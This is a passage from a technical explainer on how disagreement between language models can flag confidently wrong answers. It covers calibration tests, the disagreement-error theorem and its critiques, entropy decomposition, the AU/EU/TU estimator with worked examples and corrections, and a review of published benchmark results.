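Disagreement can identify answers on which a model is overconfident, even when the model is well calibrated overall. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with an average self-consistency of 0.95, and 950 of them are right. An auxiliary model disagrees with 40 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Only half of the 80 disputed answers are right, compared with about 99% of the other 920. A confidence of 95% is therefore accurate for the whole set but far too high for a disputed answer.

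The half-disagreement bound can sometimes prove overconfidence without an answer key. Suppose two models each give the same answer in every sample on 200 questions, but differ from each other on 60. Their disagreement rate is 30%, so their average accuracy on these questions is at most 85%. Their average self-consistency is 100%, so at least one of them is overconfident. The proof requires every question to have a single right answer, and a later section covers questions that have several.

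Consistency alone does not show whether a model is miscalibrated, or in which direction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four question-answering tests. As in Huang and colleagues' tests, the base models were well calibrated, but the post-trained ones were not always. Letting a base model reason before answering could also make its calibration worse. On mathematics, some models were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, although it appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

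### Testing a group of confident answers

The direct test for overconfidence is to compare a group of the model's confident answers with known right answers. The evaluator fixes the model, the temperature, the number of samples and a self-consistency threshold, such as 90% agreement among the samples. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results could make the model look better or worse than it is. The evaluator then draws random questions from the intended use, keeps those on which the model passes the threshold, and has experts find the right answers. The model is overconfident on this group if the share of its answers that are right is clearly below its average self-consistency.

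How precisely a labeled set measures accuracy depends on its size. If 52 of 100 answers are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 42% to 62%. That is enough to reject a claim of 90% accuracy, but not to distinguish 50% from 60%. To learn what disagreement adds, the evaluator must also measure accuracy separately for disputed and undisputed answers, with enough labels in each group.

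Ding's interval for the error rate of gpt-4.1's confident GPQA answers was 40% to 56%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 44% to 60%. Every result in the group had a self-consistency of at least 0.8, so the overconfidence is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval accounts for several participants having run the same questions. Treating the roughly 350 results as independent would have narrowed it to about 43% to 53%.

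The answer key can be wrong too. Ding mentions a question whose key is B, although gpt-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating the key as one more test taker, because logic alone cannot show whether the key or the models are wrong. An expert can recheck such questions, but should also recheck a sample of answers that match the key, because rechecking only the apparent errors can lower the measured error rate and never raise it.

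A developer who has labels can also use them to correct the confidence scores. *BAS* (2026) tested isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with an estimate of accuracy without reversing the order of any two scores. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it typically cut the ECE from between 60% and 90% to a few per cent. For the one model tested with labelled sets of different sizes, a fairly small set gave most of the benefit. How well the correction works depends on how closely the labelled questions resemble those users ask.

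Recalibration does not find the confident errors, however, because answers with the same raw score also receive the same corrected score.

### Can the disagreement rate replace labels?

Labels are expensive, so it would be useful to estimate the error rate from the rate of disagreement alone. Jiang and colleagues found that this is nearly possible for some image classifiers. They trained pairs of neural networks with the same design to sort small photographs into ten classes, then compared the networks' answers on new photographs. The results below are averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 images.

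| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

With error rates of about 34%, the disagreement rates could have been anywhere from 0% to about 68%. Jiang and colleagues use a theorem to explain why the disagreement rates matched the error rates. They treat the share of separately trained copies that give an answer as the ensemble's confidence in it. If the ensemble is calibrated for every possible answer, the expected disagreement rate between two copies equals their expected error rate.

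The proof is short for yes-or-no questions. Take all the questions on which a share q of the copies answers "yes". Two randomly chosen copies disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that "yes" is the right answer to a share q of these questions. On those, a random copy is wrong with probability 1 − q, and on the rest it is wrong with probability q. Its total error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. For q = 0.9, both rates are 18%.

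When q is 1, every copy gives the same answer, so the disagreement rate is zero. Calibration then requires the error rate to be zero too. The theorem therefore assumes there are no unanimous errors, which are the errors that comparing models cannot detect.

Jiang and colleagues note that the theorem also covers two random answers from one calibrated model. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1 was not calibrated. Its average self-consistency on GPQA was 0.89, so two samples for the same question differed at most about 21% of the time, but its most frequent answer was wrong 52% of the time.

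Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. They show that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble predicts for itself. The theorem assumes a strong form of calibration, which makes the predicted error equal the actual error almost by definition. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

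Kirsch and Gal found evidence that the theorem's assumption tends to fail where models disagree most. They trained 25 image classifiers and tested them on familiar and less familiar kinds of photograph. On both kinds, calibration worsened as they included images on which the classifiers disagreed more. Calibration was also worse overall on the less familiar photographs.

Calibration is sufficient for a model's accuracy to match its rate of agreement with a second model, but not necessary. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four items in which both rates are 50%, although the second model is badly calibrated. The models share one error, which agreement hides, but the second model also wrongly disagrees with one right answer, so the two mistakes cancel out in the agreement rate.

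The disagreement rate equals the reference model's error rate, plus the share of questions where it is right and the other model disagrees, minus the share where both models make the same error. The last two shares can easily fail to cancel, as the worked cases above show. The reference model's error rate is 30% in both cases. With independent errors, the disagreement rate is 30% + 21% − 5.4% = 45.6%, which overestimates the error rate. With dependent errors, it is 30% + 9% − 12.6% = 26.4%, which underestimates it.

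A disagreement rate can still be informative even if it doesn't equal the error rate. In Kirsch and Gal's tests, the error rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, though the theorem does not explain why. They also point out that disagreement reflects total uncertainty, not just epistemic uncertainty. Two classifiers may disagree because they learned different things or because a photograph is ambiguous, and the disagreement rate counts both cases.

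## How is disagreement between models turned into an uncertainty score?

When every model answers "yes" or "no", the share of auxiliary models that disagree with the reference model can serve as an uncertainty score. But this score ignores how confident each model is, and it doesn't work for longer answers. Researchers first developed a better score for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, and later adapted it to text.

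### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

The classical method starts from the probability that each model in an ensemble gives to each possible answer. It averages these probabilities over the models and computes the entropy of the average. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over the answers y. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and about 0.69 when two answers have half each. For M models, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

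H(average of p₁, …, p_M) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M) + I

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' entropies measures how unsure they are individually, and researchers use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which is how much knowing which model is answering would help someone predict the answer. It is zero when all the models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise, so researchers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

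Here is the split for two models that answer whether 3691 is prime, with invented probabilities:

| Model 1, probability of "No" | Model 2, probability of "No" | Total uncertainty | Members' average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the same whether both models are guessing or are confident in opposite answers, but mutual information differs between the two cases. In the last row, both models are confident and wrong, and every score is close to zero.

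In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used this split to decide which examples an expert should label. Labels cost money, so they looked for the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. That reduction is hard to measure directly when there are many parameters. However, mutual information is symmetric, so the expected reduction equals I, which can be calculated from the entropies of the answers alone. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it picks examples on which plausible versions of the model are individually confident but contradict each other. A method that looks only at total entropy can keep choosing examples that are ambiguous in themselves, whose labels provide little information about the parameters.

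*BatchBALD* (2019) notes that BALD requires only a Bayesian model, meaning one with a probability distribution over its parameters. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a neural network. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the simpler approach of training several copies of a network independently and combining their predictions. Later researchers applied the entropy split to such ensembles by treating the copies as samples from the distribution over parameters.

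### Why the method is hard to apply to text

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, extended the split to machine translation and speech recognition, where the answer is a whole sentence. The formulas stay the same, with sentences in place of labels, but they have too many terms to add up, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

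They therefore estimated the entropies from a few sentences to which the ensemble assigned high probability. For total uncertainty, they divided −ln P for each sentence by the sentence's length and averaged the results. Without the division, long sentences could look more uncertain just because of their length. Mutual information takes more computation to estimate accurately because it requires separate samples from every member. Malinin and Gales proposed reverse mutual information, a related measure that takes less computation. It captures how low a probability the individual members assign to sentences that the ensemble as a whole produces.

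In experiments with ten English-to-German translation models, the models tended to copy French input into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for French than for ordinary English input, and its AUROC for detecting French was at most 0.27, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reverse mutual information, a measure of disagreement, reached about 0.80 because the models differed more than their confidence suggested. However, total uncertainty was better at finding poor translations of ordinary English. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 100 is perfect, it scored 46, compared with 29 for the best measure of disagreement alone.

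The method is hard to apply to the assistants people use today. It needs token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Averaging those probabilities also requires models that divide text into the same tokens, and models from different developers often don't. Even with all the probabilities, two models that always state the same fact in different words would have high mutual information although they agree.

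Training several copies of a large model is also very expensive, and the copies may still share their mistakes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of the uncertainty an ensemble can reveal. They looked at the loss, which is −ln of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over a text. Some loss is unavoidable because language is unpredictable. They split the rest as follows:

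average member's avoidable loss = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − unavoidable loss)

The first bracket is the improvement from combining the models, which is possible only where they differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part. Comparing the members cannot reveal the other bracket, which includes the errors they all share. In the entropy split, these shared errors end up in the members' average entropy, so part of what looks like aleatoric uncertainty actually comes from missing knowledge.

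In the families of public models tested, making the models ten times larger reduced the error visible as disagreement by roughly 24% to 37% and the invisible error by 42% to 53%, according to the fitted curves. Disagreement therefore shrinks as models grow, but it accounts for a larger share of the remaining error. These results concern single-token prediction and depend on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows exactly.

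### An estimator that needs only the text of the answers

Hamidieh and colleagues avoid token probabilities by comparing the meanings of complete answers. Their estimator has five steps:

1. Draw n answers to the question from the reference model and n from each of m auxiliary models. They used a temperature of 0.7.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a separate language model trained for this purpose.
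3. Compute the similarity s of two answers as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
4. Average the similarity over all pairs of answers from the reference model. Call the result S_self. The AU score is 1 − S_self.
5. Average the similarity over all pairs of one answer from the reference model and one from an auxiliary model, with equal weight for each auxiliary model. Call the result S_cross. The TU score is 1 − S_cross, and the EU score is TU − AU, or S_self − S_cross.

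Hamidieh and colleagues describe TU as the sum of AU and EU, which suggests that it combines two separate pieces of evidence. Adding the formulas shows that it does not:

AU + EU = (1 − S_self) + (S_self − S_cross) = 1 − S_cross

The reference model's self-consistency cancels out of the TU score, leaving only its dissimilarity to the other models. Computing TU therefore doesn't require AU, and one answer from each model is enough for a rough estimate.

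The cancellation also means that TU can be the same in very different situations. Suppose the reference model always answers A, while half of the auxiliary models always answer A and half always answer B. If different answers have a similarity of 0, TU is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the reference model alternates between A and B while every auxiliary model answers A. AU is 0 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, so a system that looks for confident errors needs both AU and TU. It can select the answers with AU near 0 and rank them by TU. Ranking them by EU would give almost the same order, because EU equals TU when AU is 0.

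A weighted sum would let self-consistency count separately from TU. With weight λ on AU and 1 − λ on EU, the score becomes (1 − λ)TU + (2λ − 1)AU. At λ = 0.5, the score is half of TU, so it ranks answers the same way. Among answers with the same TU, a larger λ gives the less self-consistent ones higher uncertainty scores, and a smaller λ gives them lower scores. Hamidieh and colleagues recommend the unweighted sum because choosing λ well would require labeled answers.

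### What the estimator assumes

Hamidieh and colleagues use the auxiliary models in place of an ideal model, whose answers follow the true distribution of responses to the question. They assume that the auxiliary models' pooled answers follow the same distribution. Similarity to the pool is the average similarity to its members, so under this assumption S_cross equals the similarity to the ideal model.

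Taken literally, the assumption that the pool matches an ideal model is very strong. If a question has one right answer, an ideal model always gives it, so the pool can match the ideal model only if every auxiliary model is right every time. The user could then take any auxiliary model's answer and would not need a score. It is safer to read EU as a measure of distance from the other models, which is evidence of error to the extent that those models tend to be right.

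Hamidieh and colleagues say the approximation is more reasonable when the auxiliary models cover the plausible answers, are not near-copies of the reference model, and are weighted by how credible they are. They used open models of similar size from different developers and weighted them equally.

The score also depends on how similarity is measured. Embeddings of two answers to the same question can be close even if the answers conflict, because they share most of their words. Wang and Zhang describe an alternative that uses a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another. Implication may hold in only one direction. For example, "She was born in Lyon" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse. They therefore average the probability of implication in both directions, which would give this pair a similarity of about 0.5. Hamidieh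 and colleagues repeated one of their tests with this kind of measure, and TU again ranked answers better than AU.

### Three worked cases

The scores are easiest to understand when similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 for different answers. AU is then the probability that two independent samples from the reference model differ, and TU is the probability that a sample from the reference model differs from a sample from a randomly chosen auxiliary model. There are four auxiliary models in each case:

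| Reference model | Auxiliary models | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | One each always gives A, B, C and D | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A half the time, B half the time | All always give A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always A, which is wrong | All always give A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the auxiliary models give four different answers, the reference model matches one of them and differs from three, so total uncertainty (TU) is 0.75. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) would still be 0.75 if A were right and the other three models had each made a different mistake.

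EU also depends on which model is the reference. If the user had asked the model that always answers B, none of the other four would have matched it, and its EU would have been 1. The classical method's mutual information is a single value for the whole ensemble, so it cannot show that the B answer is more isolated than the A answer.

When the reference model alternates between A and B, two of its samples match half the time. Each sample also matches the auxiliary models half the time, so the two similarities cancel and EU is 0. But each auxiliary model gives the same answer every time, which suggests that the question is clear and that the reference model lacks some knowledge. The estimator assigns all the uncertainty to AU, even though it is probably epistemic. A warning system that uses only EU would miss the problem, but one that uses TU can still catch it because TU is 0.5.

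When all five models share a wrong answer, the scores are the same as for an easy question that every model gets right.

These round numbers depend on the simplified similarity measure. If the similarity between conflicting answers, measured with embeddings, were 0.8 instead of 0, the EU in the top row would fall from 0.75 to 0.15. A threshold chosen for one similarity measure therefore does not carry over to another.

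### What does an EU score of zero mean?

Hamidieh and colleagues give EU a geometric interpretation. Suppose the similarity measure is a kernel, meaning that it behaves like an inner product between vectors. Each model's distribution of answers then corresponds to a single point, the average of the vectors for its answers. Call the reference model's point μ and the ideal model's point μ*. S_self is the squared length of μ, and S_cross is the inner product of μ and μ*, so the divergence between the models is

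D = ‖μ‖² − ⟨μ, μ*⟩

D can be zero even when μ and μ* are different points, which contradicts the claim in their appendix that D is zero if and only if the two points are the same. In the case of the alternating reference model, with the pooled auxiliary models standing in for the ideal model, μ is (0.5, 0.5) and μ* is (1, 0), but D = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

A lemma later in the same appendix adds the missing condition that μ and μ* have the same length. Here, this means the reference model is exactly as consistent with itself as the ideal model. The alternating model doesn't meet the condition because its squared length is 0.5, while the ideal model's is 1. In practice the condition will often fail, since models differ in how much their answers vary.

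D can even be negative, which a distance cannot be. Suppose the reference model answers A with probability p and B otherwise, while the auxiliary models always answer A. Then EU = (1 − p)(1 − 2p):

| Probability that the reference model answers A | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

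EU is positive only when the reference model's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the other models' answers, so it mainly detects excess consistency. This makes it well suited to finding confident errors, such as the one in the bottom row, but a poor general measure of how far two models differ.

The theory is still right that, if similarity always lies between 0 and 1, the size of D cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers. A high EU therefore means that the reference model differs from the pool, but the two can also differ when EU is low.

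A symmetric version would remove the problem in the simplified cases. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, is ‖μ − μ*‖², which equals D plus a second term, ‖μ*‖² − ⟨μ, μ*⟩. Computing this term requires comparing the auxiliary answers with each other, but the estimator has already collected those answers. The alternating model then scores 0.5 instead of 0, while the other two cases in the earlier table still score 0.75 and 0. With cosine similarity, this version can still miss differences between models, because two different sets of answers can have the same average embedding.

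### The effect of drawing only two samples

The formula for AU gives values that are too low, which matters when n is small. It averages over all n² pairs of samples, including the n pairs that compare an answer with itself. Those pairs always have a similarity of 1, so AU is on average (n − 1)/n of its true value, which is 10% too low with ten samples and 50% too low with two.

TU has no such pairs if the reference model is not one of the auxiliary models, so the error in AU appears in EU with the opposite sign. For the alternating model with two samples, the expected AU is 0.25, and the expected EU is 0.25 instead of 0. Dividing by n(n − 1), the number of pairs of distinct samples, would correct the error.

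The flaw shrinks every AU score by the same factor, so it does not affect how AU ranks answers when used alone. But it can change how EU ranks them, because it raises EU most for the answers on which the reference model is least consistent. In their main comparisons, Hamidieh and colleagues drew ten samples for AU and two per model for TU and EU. The TU results are therefore a more trustworthy test of the underlying idea than the EU results.

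It's also not entirely clear from their descriptions whether the reference model counts as one of its own auxiliary models. If it does, and there are five models in total, a fifth of the TU score is really AU. In the case with answers A, B, C and D, TU would fall from 0.75 to 0.6.

### Other ways to look for disagreement

With five models and two samples from each, the estimator takes ten calls, the same number as a ten-sample test of self-consistency. It can still take longer to run. In Hamidieh and colleagues' timing test on a single graphics processor, the five-model version took 392 seconds and the one-model version took 244. The five-model version was slower mainly because the processor had to load each model in turn. With five processors running in parallel, it took about 78 seconds.

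Cross-checking with a single second model can take less computation. SAC3, the 2023 method behind the example of 3691, compares a model's answers with another model's and also rephrases the question. Ou and colleagues classify it as a method that needs only text, no training and a medium amount of computation. Hamidieh and colleagues describe a method by Xue and colleagues (2025) that saves calls by consulting the second model only when the reference model's self-consistency is intermediate. Because this method skips highly consistent answers, it can't catch confident errors.

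The remaining methods create disagreement within one model. In iterative prompting, the user asks a question, adds the model's reply to the prompt and asks again. If the model has good grounds for its answer, a candidate answer in the prompt should barely change its next reply. A large shift suggests that the model lacks knowledge. Yang and colleagues note that this approach is useful when a question has several good answers, because variation between samples then doesn't indicate a lack of knowledge. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, it has brought little benefit on ordinary questions with one answer. It would also fail to flag a false answer that the model repeats whatever the prompt contains.

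Another approach is to add random noise to the model's internal calculations and see whether the answer changes. The noisy versions take the place of the separately trained models in a classical ensemble. This requires access to the model itself, not just its text. Hamidieh and colleagues tried noisy copies of the reference model as auxiliary models and got smaller, less reliable gains than with models from other developers. This is unsurprising, because noisy copies start with the same information and errors as the reference model.

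Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, instead ask one model a varied set of questions. Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, relies on the observation that a model may answer a question wrongly but give the right answer when a different question calls for the same fact. It works as follows:

1. Generate several questions that require the same knowledge as the original, including rewordings and questions from other angles.
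2. Start a separate conversation with the model for each question. Feng and colleagues call each conversation an agent.
3. In each round, show every agent the question and answer of another agent that disagrees with it, and let it keep or change its own answer to the original question.
4. Stop when all agents agree, when every agent has kept its answer for two rounds in a row, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.
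5. Give each agent a weight proportional to R − r + 1, where R is the number of rounds and r is how often the agent changed its answer. Add up the weights behind each answer and compute the entropy.

Suppose five agents finish after four rounds. Four settle on A after changing their answers 0, 0, 1 and 1 times, and one settles on B after three changes. Agents that change their answers more often get less weight. Here the weights are in the proportions 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2, so B receives 2/20, or 10%, of the total. The entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.50 if all agents counted equally.

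Feng and colleagues report that the method improved AUROC by 3.8% to 7.5% over self-consistency methods on three question sets. They tested models of that period, including Llama 3 70B. The method seems best suited to the errors Simhi and Itzhak's team studied, in which a particular phrasing prevents the model from giving a right answer it can otherwise produce.

This method is less suited to catching wrong answers that the model gives consistently. The proof that the agents converge on the truth assumes that the model has learned the answer. Feng and colleagues also tested 50 questions whose answers the model had not learned. The agents failed to agree on 36% of them and settled on "I don't know" for 54%, both of which are useful warnings. On the other 10% they agreed on a wrong answer, which would look reliable. A model from another developer might give a different answer, so varying the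 model can complement varying the question.

The table compares what each approach requires, where n is the number of samples per model, m the number of auxiliary models, k the number of question versions and R the maximum number of rounds. The counts exclude calls to write new versions of a question or to compare answers.

| Approach | Models | Access | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy split | Several with the same vocabulary | Token probabilities | One pass per model for a single-token answer; more for sentences |
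| Similarity across models | One reference and m auxiliary | Text | n(m + 1) |
| Cross-check by a second model | Two | Text | 2k if each model answers every version once |
| Iterative prompting | One | Text, if the user estimates probabilities by sampling | At least two in sequence, and more to estimate probabilities |
| Injected noise | One | The model's internal calculations | One per noisy sample |
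| DiverseAgentEntropy | One | Text | About k + kR at most |

Wang and Zhang rate computational demands as high for DiverseAgentEntropy and medium for most methods based on repeated sampling. They compared 24 methods that need only text, using four models and four test settings. No method was best in every case, but methods that combined different signals did well under most conditions.

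## How well do the scores flag confident errors?

Most of the direct evidence comes from Hamidieh and colleagues, who proposed the AU, EU and TU scores. In their experiments, comparing models usually distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than self-consistency did. But the average improvement was modest, and most of their results cover all answers, not just the confident ones.

### Five models and ten tasks

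Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used each model in turn as the reference model on the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, which gives 5,000 combinations of model and prompt.

Every score used ten answers per prompt to keep the comparison fair. AU used ten answers from the reference model, while TU and EU used two from each of the five models.

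A larger model, Llama 3 70B, scored each model's first answer from 0 to 1 against the answer key. An answer counted as right if it scored above 0.5, or above 0.9 for translations and summaries. GPT-4o judged 100 of the same items, and its verdict differed from Llama's on only two. The researchers also checked 100 of Mistral's answers by hand and disagreed with Llama's verdict on fewer than 6%.

That rate of disagreement matters little on tasks where the models get half the answers wrong. But they got only about 5% wrong on CoQA (questions about a text, asked in a conversation) and on German-to-English translation, so the judge's mistakes could make up a large part of the apparent errors there. The manual check did not cover either task.

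### The most self-consistent answers

For their main test of confident errors, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the answers from all tasks and selected the 5% with the lowest AU. In this group, wrong answers had higher EU than right ones. They call the difference significant but show it only in a plot, without stating its size or the number of wrong answers. If they pooled all 5,000 answers, the group contains about 250.

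The result doesn't show what share of confident errors a warning would catch, or how many right answers it would flag by mistake.

Pooling the tasks could also explain part of the difference. Confident wrong answers are more likely to come from hard tasks. If the models' wording also differs more on those tasks, wrong answers will have higher EU on average even if EU can't separate right from wrong within any one task. Another result from the same paper makes this less of a concern. Among the third of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers still tended to have higher EU when the results were split by model and by task. The difference was weaker among answers with medium or high AU.

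A more informative test would compute the AUROC on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, all given with high confidence. Huang and colleagues did this for final-layer entropy, which reached 0.69 on one model and 0.73 on another. Hamidieh and colleagues do not give a comparable figure for EU.

### Results over all answers

With all models and tasks combined, TU had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for AU. The table gives each task's results, averaged over the five models. The error counts follow from the models' accuracies.

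| Task | Wrong answers out of 500 | AUROC of AU | AUROC of EU | AUROC of TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (factual questions, some ambiguous) | 238 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 23 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 236 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 183 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| NQ-open (real search queries) | 251 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
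| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 315 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 208 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 129 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| WMT16 (German-to-English translation) | 28 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 385 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

TU has a higher average than AU on every task. The clearest gain is on HotpotQA, where self-consistency was only slightly better than chance and the models made enough errors for a meaningful test. The gains on CoQA and translation are just as large but much less certain. Mistral's AUROC on CoQA rose from 0.458 with AU to 0.819 with TU, but it gave only five wrong answers there. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.82 based on 5 wrong and 95 right answers has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. With 40 wrong and 60 right answers, the margin is still about ±0.1. The difference between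 AU and TU is somewhat more certain than either value alone, because both scores rank the same answers.

The error bars in the paper probably understate this uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues computed them by repeatedly sampling a random 80% of the questions. If no question could appear twice in a subsample, the error bars are about half as wide as they should be.

EU alone was often close to chance. In 11 of the 50 combinations of model and task, its AUROC was below 0.5, so right answers tended to have higher EU than wrong ones. One reason is that EU misses many errors caused by a lack of knowledge. It can still be useful for answers with low AU.

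The paper's AUROCs for translation conflict. One table gives averages of 0.32 for AU and 0.38 for TU, while another gives values for the individual models of 0.65 to 0.81 for AU and 0.81 to 0.90 for TU. The averages above use the second set, which fits the rest of the paper better. The translation result also looks weaker when measured by correlation with BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality. That correlation was −0.32 for both AU and TU, so adding other models made almost no difference.

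With Mistral as the reference model, TU averaged 0.72 over eight tasks, compared with 0.64 for the best other method, but at least one other method beat it on four of the tasks. On GSM8K, SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other samples from the same model, scored 0.77 and TU scored 0.61. MIT News's statement that TU "consistently outperformed other measures" is therefore true of the average but not of every task. No other method was best on every task, so TU is still a reasonable default when nobody knows in advance which method suits the questions.

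### What do these values mean for a single warning?

The share of errors the system catches depends on the threshold, and the share of warnings that are correct depends on both the threshold and how common errors are. An AUROC of 0.746 therefore does not mean that either share is 75%.

If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves with the same spread, and a system sets its threshold to flag 10% of right answers, the AUROC determines the share of wrong answers the system catches. The last two columns of the table are estimates under these assumptions, not measurements. The table also includes Hamidieh and colleagues' tests of two larger commercial models on SimpleQA.

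| Reference model and test | AUROC of AU | AUROC of TU | Errors caught with AU | Errors caught with TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, ten tasks | 0.707 | 0.746 | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.70 | 17% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.58 | 12% | 16% |

Flagging answers at random would catch 10%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TU is only slightly better than that.

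About 40% of the answers in the ten tasks were wrong. At that rate, out of 1,000 answers, TU would flag about 146 of the 400 wrong ones and 60 of the 600 right ones, so 71% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 67% for AU. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, TU would flag about 18 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so only 16% of its warnings would be correct, although the AUROC is the same. In both cases, TU would miss nearly two thirds of the wrong answers.

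### Where TU did worse or made little difference

TU had a lower AUROC than AU in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance, but two were large, both for Llama. Using TU instead of AU lowered the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626 on GSM8K and from 0.808 to 0.713 on NQ-open.

Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that a strong model can be penalized for disagreeing with less reliable auxiliary models. This explanation fits the results on GSM8K, where Llama was the most accurate of the five models, with 69% right, while Mistral and Gemma each got fewer than 40% right. It fits NQ-open less well, because Llama was the third most accurate model on that task. On both tasks, self-consistency already predicted Llama's errors better than those of most other models, so comparing models had less room to improve the predictions.

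The GSM8K results also depend on how the researchers ran the test. Qwen2.5-7B got 61% right in their experiments, but Gorbett and Jana measured 90% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same benchmark. The difference is too large to be due to chance and could come from the prompts, the sampling or the grading. Disagreement is less informative when the auxiliary model is weaker or badly prompted.

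The benefit was also small when the system had to answer most questions. At 90% coverage, where the system declines the most uncertain tenth of questions, TU gave higher accuracy than AU on four tasks, the same on two and lower on four. Even a perfect score could not help much at this setting. On HotpotQA, the models got about 63.4% right overall, and removing only wrong answers would raise this to 70.4% at most. TU reached 66.9% and AU 64.9%. On GSM8K, accuracy could rise from 52.8% to 58.7% at most, but TU reached only 53.3% and AU 54.0%.

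However, TU had a lower AURC than AU on all ten tasks. On HotpotQA, the AURC was 0.206 for TU and 0.304 for AU. Unlike accuracy at 90% coverage, AURC also reflects how accurate the system is when it answers only the questions it is most certain about. Because TU had a much lower AURC but similar accuracy at 90% coverage, it must mainly improve the order of the answers a system would keep. Those answers include the confident errors, so this is indirect evidence that TU helps flag them. The improvement is most useful to a system that can decline many questions.

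### More samples and different models

Drawing more samples from one model helped less than using other models. In a separate test on TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues increased the number of samples for AU from 5 to 20. Its AUROC, averaged over the five models, rose only from 0.74 to 0.77. TU reached 0.89 with a single answer from each of five models. This supports MIT News's claim that TU often needs fewer queries, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because TU's average for the same ten-answer set-up on TriviaQA is 0.87 in this test and 0.82 in the main results.

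The choice of similarity measure also affected the gain. When the researchers replaced embeddings with a model that judges whether one answer implies another, TU's average AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while AU's barely changed. By contrast, choosing the best weights for AU and EU would have raised the average AUROC by at most 0.025 on any of the nine tasks with consistent figures, which supports the researchers' decision to use an unweighted sum.

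With Mistral as the reference model, the first two auxiliary models provided most of the benefit, and TU outperformed AU with even one. Each model contributed a fixed number of answers in this test, so larger ensembles also had more answers to compare.

Hamidieh and colleagues varied the models' sizes as well:

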